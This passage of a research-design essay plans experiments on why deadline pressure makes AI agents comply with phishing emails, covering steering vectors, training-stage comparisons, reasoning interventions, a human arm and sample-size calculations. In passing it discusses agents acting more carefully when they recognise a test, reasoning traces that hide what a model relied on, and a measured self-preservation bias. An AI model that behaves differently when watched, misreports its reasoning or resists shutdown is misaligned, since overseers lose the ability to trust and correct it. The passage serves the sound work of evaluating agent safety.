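### Steering a model towards hurry

If a deadline does harm without changing the model's reasoning, a researcher can look for the cause in the model's internal activity. Anthropic notes that its method for finding emotion vectors would work for many other concepts, so the researcher could use stories about people in a rush to find a "hurried" vector. Adding this vector to runs with a distant deadline tests whether it can raise compliance. Subtracting it from runs with a noon deadline is more informative, because if the deadline's effect disappears, the effect probably depends on that pattern of activity.

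These tests need controls. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared a steering vector with random ones and found that the random vectors reproduced none of its effects on three tasks. Steering also slightly lowered the model's general accuracy. A "hurried" vector that made the agent worse at everything could raise compliance for reasons unrelated to hurry, so researchers should also test the steered agent on ordinary tasks. Very strong steering can stop a model from replying at all, which would look like safety in a test that records only compliance.

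Even a clear result would not show whether the vector makes the agent worse at recognising phishing or more willing to take a risk that it recognises. Researchers would need to score detection and compliance separately to distinguish the two. The result would also not show where the model learned the pattern. Outside researchers can run such tests only on models whose weights are public.

### Before and after assistant training

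A base model has learned to predict text but has had no assistant training. If it already complies more when given a noon deadline, the behaviour probably comes from human writing, as the learned-response explanation predicts. If the behaviour appears only after assistant training, that training probably created it, perhaps by rewarding quick cooperation.

The open model Olmo 3 allows this comparison because versions from several stages of its training are public. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used these versions to study whether models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. The distinction was present in the base model, became clearer after training on example answers, and changed little after that.

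A base model can't reliably operate email tools, so the researcher would give every version the same written log of an assistant at work. The log would end just after the phishing email, and the researcher would compare the probabilities each version assigns to two continuations, one that sends the password and one that reports the email. This comparison is cleaner than one between a base model and a working agent, but a model that assigns a high probability to a reply in a log might not send that reply as an agent.

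A late-stage model that checks too little may also have learned to be brief from a cap on answer length during training, which has nothing to do with hurried people. Developers often set such caps to save money. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 4,000 tokens, it then wrote only about 5,000 tokens per mathematics problem with room for 64,000, compared with 27,000 before the training. Its accuracy with that much room fell by 30 points.

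### Risks that the agent states before complying

Goal conflict predicts that an agent will write that a request is risky and then comply. Researchers can count the runs in which this happens, but written reasoning is an incomplete record. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. If agents mention risks as rarely, fewer than 20 of every 100 runs in which an agent registered the risk and complied would look like goal conflict, and the rest would look like a failure to check.

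The reasoning can also contain steps that the model did not use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction.

Two interventions would give better evidence than a count. In the first, the researcher stops the agent's reasoning at several points and requires an action each time. If the agent already complies before it has written anything about the risk, the later statement probably played no part in the decision. This could happen, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes evidence that models often commit to an answer early in their reasoning. In the second, the researcher deletes the sentence about the risk and lets the agent continue. If compliance rises, the sentence was reducing it. If compliance stays the same, the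 sentence may have had no effect, or the agent may have worked out the risk again from the email.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave more carefully when a task looks like a test. Checking its output for remarks about being tested would miss most such cases. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations by the internal activity of all six models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognising a test. The internal signal barely predicted which answers showed recognition, with correlations below 0.19. However, the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the others from real conversations, so the signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style.

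If an agent recognizes the proposed study as a test, its behavior could look like support for the warning-sign explanation. A crude demand for a password within ten minutes resembles many published test items, so an agent might report the email because it looks like a test, but fall for the same email at work. Making the task realistic would help, but the researcher also needs to find out whether recognizing the test changes the result.

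*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to do this. Steering the model Nemotron away from test recognition left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, whereas steering it towards recognition lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Recognising a test could therefore change that model's behaviour, but probably hadn't distorted the original result much. If urgent wording still raised phishing detection after researchers suppressed test recognition, the warning-sign explanation would be more convincing. The suppression might be incomplete, though, and researchers would have to check that it didn't also affect the agent's knowledge of fraud.

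### The same emails for people

A human arm would use the same emails and bid. Participants would play an office assistant with a directory and a helpdesk, without being told that the study was about phishing. This arm would show whether the same changes harm people and agents, and could fill in the question marks in the prediction table. But models learn from how people write about hurry, which may differ from how hurried people behave.

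A limit on viewing time is the human counterpart of a reasoning budget. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes measures of time pressure that compare the time available with the time required, and cites a warning that a time limit doesn't necessarily create pressure. Researchers should therefore first measure how long people take on each email with no limit, then allow perhaps half that time.

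Researchers can't secretly shorten the time people have, because participants would notice the limit after an email or two. The researchers can still mention a noon deadline and give participants as long as they like. That condition would show how much the idea of a deadline harms people's performance when they lose no time, which the experiments on human deadlines did not measure.

The irrelevant text is also too long for human participants, since 30,000 tokens is roughly 22,000 words, or about an hour and a half of reading. Humans and agents could both read a version of about 1,500 words, with only the agents also reading the long version.

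Human participants cost more than agent runs, so the human arm could use half of the 32 combinations. Gwadz, Collins and colleagues (2017) planned such a trial in *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, to test five ways of helping people with HIV get treatment, with 512 participants in 16 conditions. Testing each way in a separate trial of that size would take 2,560 participants. With 512 people, comparing one half with the other has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, slightly less than the effect of the deadline in *Email fraud*.

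Testing only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. The effect of a deadline can't be distinguished from a joint effect of the other four factors, nor the interaction between any two factors from the interaction among the other three. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment*, which used the same approach with six factors, assumes that such complicated interactions are negligible. That is usually reasonable, but experiments on agents don't need the assumption because agents can easily be run on every combination.

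Several differences between people and agents would remain. Each person handles many emails and may learn, tire or become suspicious, while an agent can start each email afresh. Participants know that the bid is imaginary. The agent may have seen similar frauds in training, and it can search old correspondence word for word. The researchers should therefore compare how much each change affects people and agents, and put little weight on which catches more phishing overall.

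### How many emails the study needs

Suppose an agent detects 90% of phishing emails under one condition and 80% under another. The researcher wants an 80% chance of finding this difference (the power) and a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for such calculations. For two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, and a different set of emails in each condition, it becomes

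n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance, and here they add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The difference is 0.10, so

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 196

The study therefore needs about 196 independent phishing emails per condition, and as many legitimate ones to detect a similar difference in false alarms. If the researcher names three main comparisons in advance and divides the 5% risk equally among them, the number rises to about 262.

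Using the same emails in every condition reduces the number of emails needed, because an email that is hard in one condition is usually hard in another. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the term 0.25 falls to 0.13 and about 102 emails are enough. Writing 196 is still sensible, since nobody knows the correlation beforehand. Running 196 phishing and 196 legitimate emails in all 32 combinations takes 12,544 runs per model.

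Running 20 emails ten times each would also produce 200 results, but it wouldn't replace testing 196 different emails. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) points out that measuring one person's height ten times provides only one independent piece of information about people's heights. Similarly, ten runs on one email show how the agent handles that email, but very little about how it handles phishing in general.

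The loss depends on how similar the results for one email are, which researchers measure with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same email are no more alike than runs on different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With m emails and k runs of each, the effective sample size is

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, ten runs on each of 20 emails are equivalent to about 36 independent results. A hundred runs on each are equivalent to just under 40, and more runs can't raise the total above 40.

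Treating repeated runs of the same email as independent makes chance differences look real. In Lazic's example, with ten observations in each group and a correlation of 0.30, the false positive risk rises from 5% to 37%. Miller found that allowing for related questions in language model tests could triple the margin of error. The remedy is to average the runs for each email and treat the email as the unit of analysis. The calm and urgent versions of an email should also be grouped together, as should emails from the same template, so a sample of 196 independent emails requires 196 different deceptions.

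A few repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the randomness in each email's score. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the average, but even an unlimited number can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. These calculations concern one model, so the researcher would have to repeat the study on others.

The strongest agents are also harder to test, because some of them caught every phishing email in AgentPhishing. Distinguishing 99% detection from 98% takes about 2,300 emails per condition. Harder emails, which the agent catches about 90% of the time without pressure, would be more practical. The researcher can find these emails in a pilot study, but then has to measure that rate again in new runs, because some of the emails will have fooled the agent only by chance.
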